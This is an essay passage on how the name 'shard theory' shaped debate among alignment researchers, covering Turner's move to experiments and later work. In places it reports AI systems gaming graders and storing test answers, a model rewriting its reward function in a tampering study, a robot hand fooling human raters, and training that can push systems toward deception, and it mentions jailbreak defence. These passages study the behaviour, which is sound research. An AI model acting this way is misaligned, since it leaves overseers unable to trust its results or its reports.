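An agent that looked for the answer key would come closer to showing an interest in reward than one that had stored the answers to three tests, because an agent that wanted only to pass would have an obvious use for the key. But the search alone would not show why the agent wanted it. The agent might value a high score for its own sake, need one for some other goal, or not know what the task requires. Training might also have reinforced finding out about the scorer, and the agent might have kept the habit without valuing the score.

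The table separates the two questions for the systems that people have actually observed.

| Case | Did the system exploit a grader? | Did it value reward for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|
| Maze-solving mouse | No, it sometimes ignored the only source of reward | Probably not, as it seems to have had no concept of reward |
| Language models that store test answers | Yes | Unknown, as several motives would produce the same program |
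| Claude in Anthropic's tampering study | Rarely, by rewriting its reward function | Little sign of it, though the study tested only tampering |

If a model only exploits weak tests, better tests should remove much of the problem, but if it values the score itself, they leave its motive unchanged and give it more reason to take control of the scoring. To find out which kind of model they have, developers would need to offer it the choice in Turner's definition, in settings where it believes the choice is real, and see whether it gives up the task for the reward.

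## How identification with the name affected the debate

Jan Kulveit, whose review accused shard theory of mostly repeating older work, also considered why it had become so popular. He thought the September post illustrated both the good side and the "pathologies" of the LessWrong community. The good side was that shard theory had "reached critical mass" as a social phenomenon, and its ideas had become visible to alignment researchers, who learn what to read from conversations, votes and series of posts. But he also thought writers on the site may get "more credit for reinventing stuff under new names than pointing to relevant existing research". He concluded that people probably had to read at least the basics of shard theory to understand what many others were talking about.

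Supporters of the name can point to the first half of this review. The ideas were scattered across neuroscience, machine learning and old forum posts, and more people discussed them once they had a memorable name. Trainees joined the project and serious critics wrote replies. Sceptics can point to the second half and argue that the name drew votes because it sounded good, made it harder to see where the ideas came from, and led people to accept or reject separate claims as a bundle. They may both be right, since attention can bring in both careful critics and uncritical fans.

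### Readers, critics and recruits

The moderator who curated the September post called it "Big if true" and praised its depth. The moderator expected that thinking about the theory would lead to a better understanding of people and artificial networks, even if some of the details were wrong. But the moderator also feared that shard theory "gets a bit too much popularity from the coolness of the name", even while adding to its popularity by curating the post.

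The name cannot explain all of the popularity, because the highest-scoring post in the sequence, Turner's essay on reward, never uses the word "shard". The name may have mattered more in persuading people to look at the theory at all. Geoffrey Miller began his critique by noting how much interest shard theory had provoked on three forums in recent months. He later told a commenter that he wanted to make it more consistent with behaviour genetics and evolutionary psychology "so it could have more impact in those fields", and warned that researchers in both can be prickly about people who ignore their findings. He also saw parallels with existing ideas in evolutionary psychology, such as conflict within one person between different adaptive strategies. Without the name, he would have had to work out which posts belonged together before he could criticise them.

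Some readers offered practical help. One argued that people with bad character often give themselves away even in obvious tests, where a rational schemer would behave well, and that the best investors, for example, seldom fall for charlatans. The reader wondered whether developers could recreate in AI training the conditions that made human character so hard to fake, and said they knew people who would probably fund research on how such traits evolve. Another commenter, apparently Kaj Sotala, called shard theory one of the most promising approaches to human values on the site. He joked that he was biased because it was similar to his own approach, which he also considered one of the most promising. He first responded by welcoming the work, although he had a better claim than most to have had the idea earlier.

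Alex Rozenshteyn thought people conflated agents that optimise a utility function with agents that carry out a learned policy, and he valued shard theory because it seemed to explore the second kind in depth. He mentioned it together with "simulators", another named idea from the same forum, which holds that language models are best understood as simulating the characters and situations in their text. His comment is evidence that the name helped at least one reader organise a subject. It doesn't show how many others it helped, since people who found the name useless had less reason to comment.

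The maze research is the clearest product of recruitment. Trainees did much of the work, which led to a paper by Turner and five co-authors. The name may have brought in people who would otherwise have done something else, since a trainee choosing a project could see that Team Shard existed, what it believed and whom to ask. But this inference is weak, because Turner already had a reputation and MATS would have sent him trainees whatever he called his project.

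### What people took the name to cover

As early as September 2022, Pope and Turner tried to narrow the meaning of "shard theory". People were also using the name for insights about AI that came from thinking about the theory of human values. "We don't like this ambiguous usage", they wrote, and proposed calling these "insights from shard theory" instead. Even Turner did not adopt the proposal, and he admitted in the discussion of *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* that the meaning was "contextual (unfortunately)".

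Readers applied the name even more broadly. One called the September post one of the most important on LessWrong because it cast doubt on arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would behave like a single-minded maximiser. Yet one of the post's authors told another reader that they had deliberately avoided discussing what the theory implied for alignment. Nate Soares (So8res) titled his reply "Contra shard theory", but he aimed much of it at what he called "TurnTrout's proposal", the training plan about diamonds. Someone who read only the titles could have thought that the first reader and Soares disagreed about the same claim.

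The set of claims associated with shard theory could also grow in conversation. Daniel Filan introduced Pope on AXRP as one of the leading researchers behind shard theory and asked what "shard theory people" think. In the same interview, Pope attacked the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an intelligent system can have almost any goal. He said people had arrived at it by introspection and by ways of thinking that failed to predict deep learning. Filan replied that if brains learn much as artificial networks do, introspection ought to be a fairly good method. Pope answered that introspection reveals only what a mind has learned, whereas the thesis is about what different kinds of training would produce. He added that language models' descriptions of their own thinking are often completely wrong.

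None of this is among Lawrence Chan's nine theses, and someone could accept all nine and still think that training might give a mind nearly any goal. But a listener who heard the argument in an interview about shard theory might well consider it part of the theory.

Judging shard theory as a whole loses information about its individual theses. Suppose a reader gives each of Chan's nine theses a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all nine are true is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so at least one is probably false, but the reader should still expect about eight to be true. The theses are not really independent, and nobody has claimed 90% for all of them. Still, the example shows how two readers could hold the same beliefs while one identifies as a supporter of shard theory and the other as a sceptic.

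People also came to write about shard theory as though it were a group with official spokesmen. A commenter who answered one of Miller's points about genes began, "I don't speak for Shard Theory but I for one". Chan asked readers not to blame Team Shard for justifications that he had left out. These remarks were considerate, but anyone can say what follows from a set of assumptions without speaking for the group. Chan also reported that shard theorists were divided over whether the brain's reward circuits can respond to its model of the world. If they can, reward might respond to thoughts about family or status, a possibility that Turner's argument about the genome was meant to rule out.

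### An argument that began with a resemblance

An exchange under the September post shows that labels could hinder discussion, though people sometimes overcame this. A reader objected that shard theory resembled reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and seemed to share its flaws. In RLHF, people rate what a system does and the ratings become its reward. In one well-known failure, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to have picked the object up.

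Someone who appears to be Turner answered that if shard theory is true, processes like RLHF are the only ones known to have produced values compatible with human ones, so he would put less trust in the theory that condemned RLHF. This follows if shard theory is true, but the reader had no reason to accept that it was. A defender who already believes a theory can answer almost any objection to it this way, and the reply is one of the better signs that commitment to shard theory affected how its proponents heard criticism.

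Turner, if it was him, also asked for a concrete case, and the reader gave one. A programmer who mentions a possible security hole alarms the users, suffers for it, and learns to keep quiet next time. Turner agreed that this pushed towards deception in such cases, but thought the reader's general conclusion was too broad. He added that if a system is rewarded for misleading people, training strengthens whatever computations produced the behaviour, and these need not include any thought of deceiving anyone. The reader had already allowed for this, suggesting that the result might be a habit of seeking approval rather than deception as such.

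A third commenter would not take a side until someone specified the rewards. The commenter thought there were some "kinda dumb obvious things to try" that nobody had strong reason to expect to succeed or fail. By this point the participants were discussing rewards and what they strengthen, and the resemblance to RLHF no longer mattered much.

### Suggestive words

In 2024 Turner published an essay about words that make a claim seem more established than it is. The current version, *Danger of Suggestive Terminology*, quotes an old complaint about programmers who name a program's main loop "understand". The complaint's writer advised them to name it G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understands something. Turner lists words that he thinks mislead alignment researchers in the same way, including "reward", "agents", "utility" and "power-seeking" (a term he used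 in his best-known earlier work), but he does not list "shard".

A commenter proposed "shard" as another troublesome word, along with "subagent", "goal" and "deception". The commenter noted that many such words concern agency or the parts of agents, and thought sloppy reasoning was easiest on that subject. They had seen this confusion mostly among trainees and other junior people, and much less among experienced researchers. They suspected that one cause was very junior people recruiting even more junior people, with so little time to explain anything that they relied on analogies and suggestive words. If so, the names that work best for recruiting people may also be the most likely to confuse them.

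In the discussion of the original version of the essay, *Dreams of AI Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used a good test for suggestive words. Turner thought that a well-known argument by Ajeya Cotra about the dangers of AI depended heavily on the word "reward". Greenblatt replied that the argument would be just as good if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". They still disagreed about Cotra's argument, but the test gave them a way to examine it.

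The same test works on "shard". Instead of saying that a baby's juice-shard bids for a plan, one can say that the habits and plans which juice has rewarded make her more likely to carry it out. This wording keeps the account of how she learned to reach, turn and plan, but drops the suggestion that all these tendencies form one unit, which grows or shrinks as a whole and competes with other units. The word's main addition to the argument was therefore one of the claims that had the least direct evidence in 2022. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* topic page stated that "an appreciable fraction of a neural network is composed of shards". This was presumably a description of the theory, but a newcomer could easily take it for a finding.

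People can keep a label after giving up the idea it stood for. One participant in the discussion of Turner's essay posts under the name "mesaoptimizer" but no longer endorses the term or the concept as a way of thinking about alignment.

### Why Turner stopped writing theory

In a forum thread, Turner said he had burned out and turned to experiments partly because of how people had received his ideas. He felt "gaslit" by people who told him that everyone already knew his ideas or that they themselves had invented them long ago, but who didn't seem to him to understand what he was saying. He was "sick of it" and did not want to post much on the site, so he "decided to just get results empirically".

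Turner's frustration and the charge of unoriginality may have had the same cause. Most researchers accepted several of the theory's claims in a weak form but not in the strong form that Turner meant. A listener who heard the weak form would reply that it was already known, and Turner would conclude that the listener hadn't understood. This explanation is a guess, since no record of such conversations is available, but it doesn't require bad faith from anyone. A shared name could make the misunderstanding more likely, because a listener who had already matched "shard theory" with something familiar had less reason to ask which claim Turner meant.

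Turner's critics in the thread were fairly friendly. One participant asked whether they had contributed to the problem, and Turner said no, adding that he had almost always enjoyed talking with them, even when they disagreed. Another offered to interview him and try writing up the introductory material. Turner also said that LessWrong's review of posts from 2022 had shown that more people appreciated the shard theory posts than he had realised. His gloomier view of their reception had already helped to drive him away from theory.

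In 2023, after the move to experiments had begun, Turner published a joke post announcing that shard theory had been confirmed. Engineers split large language models into several files for downloading and call the files "shards". Turner wrote that while downloading a model called gpt-neox-20b, he noticed it had exactly 46 of them, and he concluded that shard theory was correct, at least for this model. He joked that his own team, which had found only parts of a "cheese-shard", looked naive beside engineers who could print the number of shards.

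The joke is partly about the theory's missing definition. A reader of the September post had seriously asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether the number changes over time, and nobody could say. Turner pretended that GPT-4 had identified some of the 46. One makes a model recommend just one more LessWrong post before the user takes any real-world action. Another makes it believe, after learning an answer, that it knew it all along. Turner had accused some of his readers of something similar.

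He also told readers, apparently in earnest, to stop arguing in huge comment threads about which speculative approaches would work and to find ways of testing their beliefs. He called shard theory a "navel-gazing edifice" and regretted the months he had spent arguing about it. Members of Team Shard had joked about their own side from the beginning, and people who do that can still be attached to it. But it is unusual for the founder of a theory to make fun of the time he spent defending it.

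### The name after 2022

The shift to experiments also changed the vocabulary. The forum posts would have used the word "shard", but Mini and colleagues wrote in their paper on the maze that closeness to the cheese "perceptually activated" the network's pursuit of it. This wording kept the idea that different situations activate different aims but didn't use the name, and a machine-learning researcher could understand it without reading the sequence.

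Turner joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist. In October 2024 he published an overview of his work, *My Research*, which starts with low-impact AI, a subject he had studied before shard theory. In November 2025 he posted results on defending Google's Gemini models against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing what its developers trained it to refuse (Turner, 2025). One training method cut the success rate of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Another method, which trained the model's internal activations, was less effective but caused few extra refusals. Turner and his trainees had also used activations to steer the maze network, but he explained the new results without mentioning shards.

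Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) recounts that he had spent months trying to prevent Google from selling its AI to the American military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He now describes himself as an independent alignment researcher. The essay does not mention shard theory.

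The table lists some later uses of the name and some places where one might have expected it.

| Date | Work | Use of the name |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Turner's joke post | In mockery |
| June 2023 | Pope's interview on AXRP | As the name of a theory and a community |
| October 2023 | The paper on the maze network | Not in the main text |
| 2024 | *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* | In the title, with a warning that shards lack a mechanistic definition |
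| June 2024 | Rishika Bose's review | In the title, to ask whether the theory is true of people |
| November 2025 | Turner's posts on jailbreaks | Not used to explain the results |
| June 2026 | Turner's essay on leaving Google DeepMind | Not used |

By 2024, newcomers were putting the name in their titles, while Turner used it less often to explain his results. He kept "Team Shard" for his MATS stream, so the name has lasted better as a label for a group than for a theory.

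### Signs of lock-in and signs against it

Identification with a name could do lasting harm through lock-in, in which people keep defending or dismissing a claim because they have taken a side. Turner described a way this might happen. In a comment about practical uses of shard theory, he imagined logging in to find that his friend John had complimented his post. If he was thinking at that moment about how good John's compliment felt, the reward would make him more likely to act in ways that win approval. By the same reasoning, praise for Team Shard could have strengthened its members' interest in the evidence or their loyalty to the team, depending on what they were thinking about when they read it. Turner did not apply the idea to his own group, and nobody has tested it there.

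Parts of the debate look like lock-in. Turner downvoted Charlie Steiner's critical post because of its title, and the reply about RLHF relied on the theory being true to cast doubt on a criticism of it. Turner wrote in the original version of his essay on suggestive words that he had given up on communicating with most people who had been in the community for more than about three years. He suspected that they saw him as "an Optimist" whose points they had to fight "at any cost". Either his opponents were judging his arguments by his label, or he was labeling them to explain away their disagreement.

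The proponents also changed their minds in public, which is harder to explain if they were locked in to the name. Turner conceded that calling the work a "theory" may have been a mistake. He also came to think it more likely than he had in 2022 that the genome can access interesting mental events and that trained models will seek reward. His team asked outsiders for forecasts before publishing results that might have embarrassed the team.

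The timing makes these concessions a little less impressive. Turner lowered his estimate about the genome in August 2022, when the project was most active. He raised it tenfold in October 2024, when he was no longer writing much theory and had less invested in the argument. One would expect this pattern if attachment had made him slow to change his mind. But he cited a new technique, gradient routing, as his reason for the increase, and a researcher with no attachment would probably have responded to it the same way.

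The best evidence against lock-in among the critics is that Soares, who had already published his objections, paid Chan $3,000 for his summary of the nine theses. A critic who cared only about winning would have had little reason to pay for a clear statement of the view he opposed. The payment doesn't show that the summary changed Soares's mind, and it isn't evidence about other critics.

The next table compares lock-in with plain disagreement as explanations of the main episodes. All the readings in the last two columns are inferences.

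| Episode | If identification caused lock-in | If people simply disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Turner downvotes a critical post over its title | Expected | Plausible, as the title could mislead people |
| Turner gives up on most long-standing members | Expected | Plausible after repeated failures to persuade them |
| Turner raises his estimate about the genome tenfold | Surprising, unless his attachment had faded | Expected, given new evidence |
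| The maze paper's main text avoids the word "shard" | Surprising | Expected, as most academic readers would not know it |
| Soares pays for a summary of shard theory | Surprising | Expected of a critic who wants to know what he is rejecting |

Plain disagreement can explain all five episodes, while lock-in can explain only two without further assumptions. But the table would not show a milder effect, such as a proponent taking two years instead of one to accept a point, or a reader skipping a post because "shard" is in its title.

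### How much people really disagreed

Turner himself wrote that perhaps people "just naturally and unbiasedly disagree this much", but he doubted it. Greenblatt replied that they do. He said that hardly anybody disputed that some words in the field were misleading, but that people really did disagree about Turner's much stronger claim that a lot of the case for accidents with AI "comes down to a set of subtle word games". Greenblatt rejected that claim, but he agreed that many particular arguments for the danger were poor, and he basically agreed with Turner's advice not to trust the community's concepts without checking them. These concessions suggest that he was not opposing Turner regardless of the merits.

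Another commenter tried to explain their strong urge to push back on posts like Turner's. They accepted that only a handful of people understood the arguments about AI risk well enough to avoid being fooled by suggestive names. But they objected that a long list of other people's mistakes also discredits the few who don't make them, and that a field's success depends much more on its best work than on its average. By the same reasoning, weak arguments from people who liked the name "shard theory" are not evidence against the careful versions of its claims.

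Some of the friction came from tone. Turner admitted that he sometimes became combative online and said he wished he didn't. One commenter who had found him combative guessed that the real irritant was an impression that Turner wanted to be the person everyone trusted. Another worried about having to watch their wording, since Turner might wrongly take an ordinary phrase such as "the purpose of RL is to maximise reward" as a sign of confusion. This commenter proposed criticising people's arguments rather than their vocabulary, unless the vocabulary had led them into a mistake.

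In the version of the essay on his website, Turner has since removed the remarks about being seen as an Optimist and about giving up on long-standing members, but he kept the list of words.
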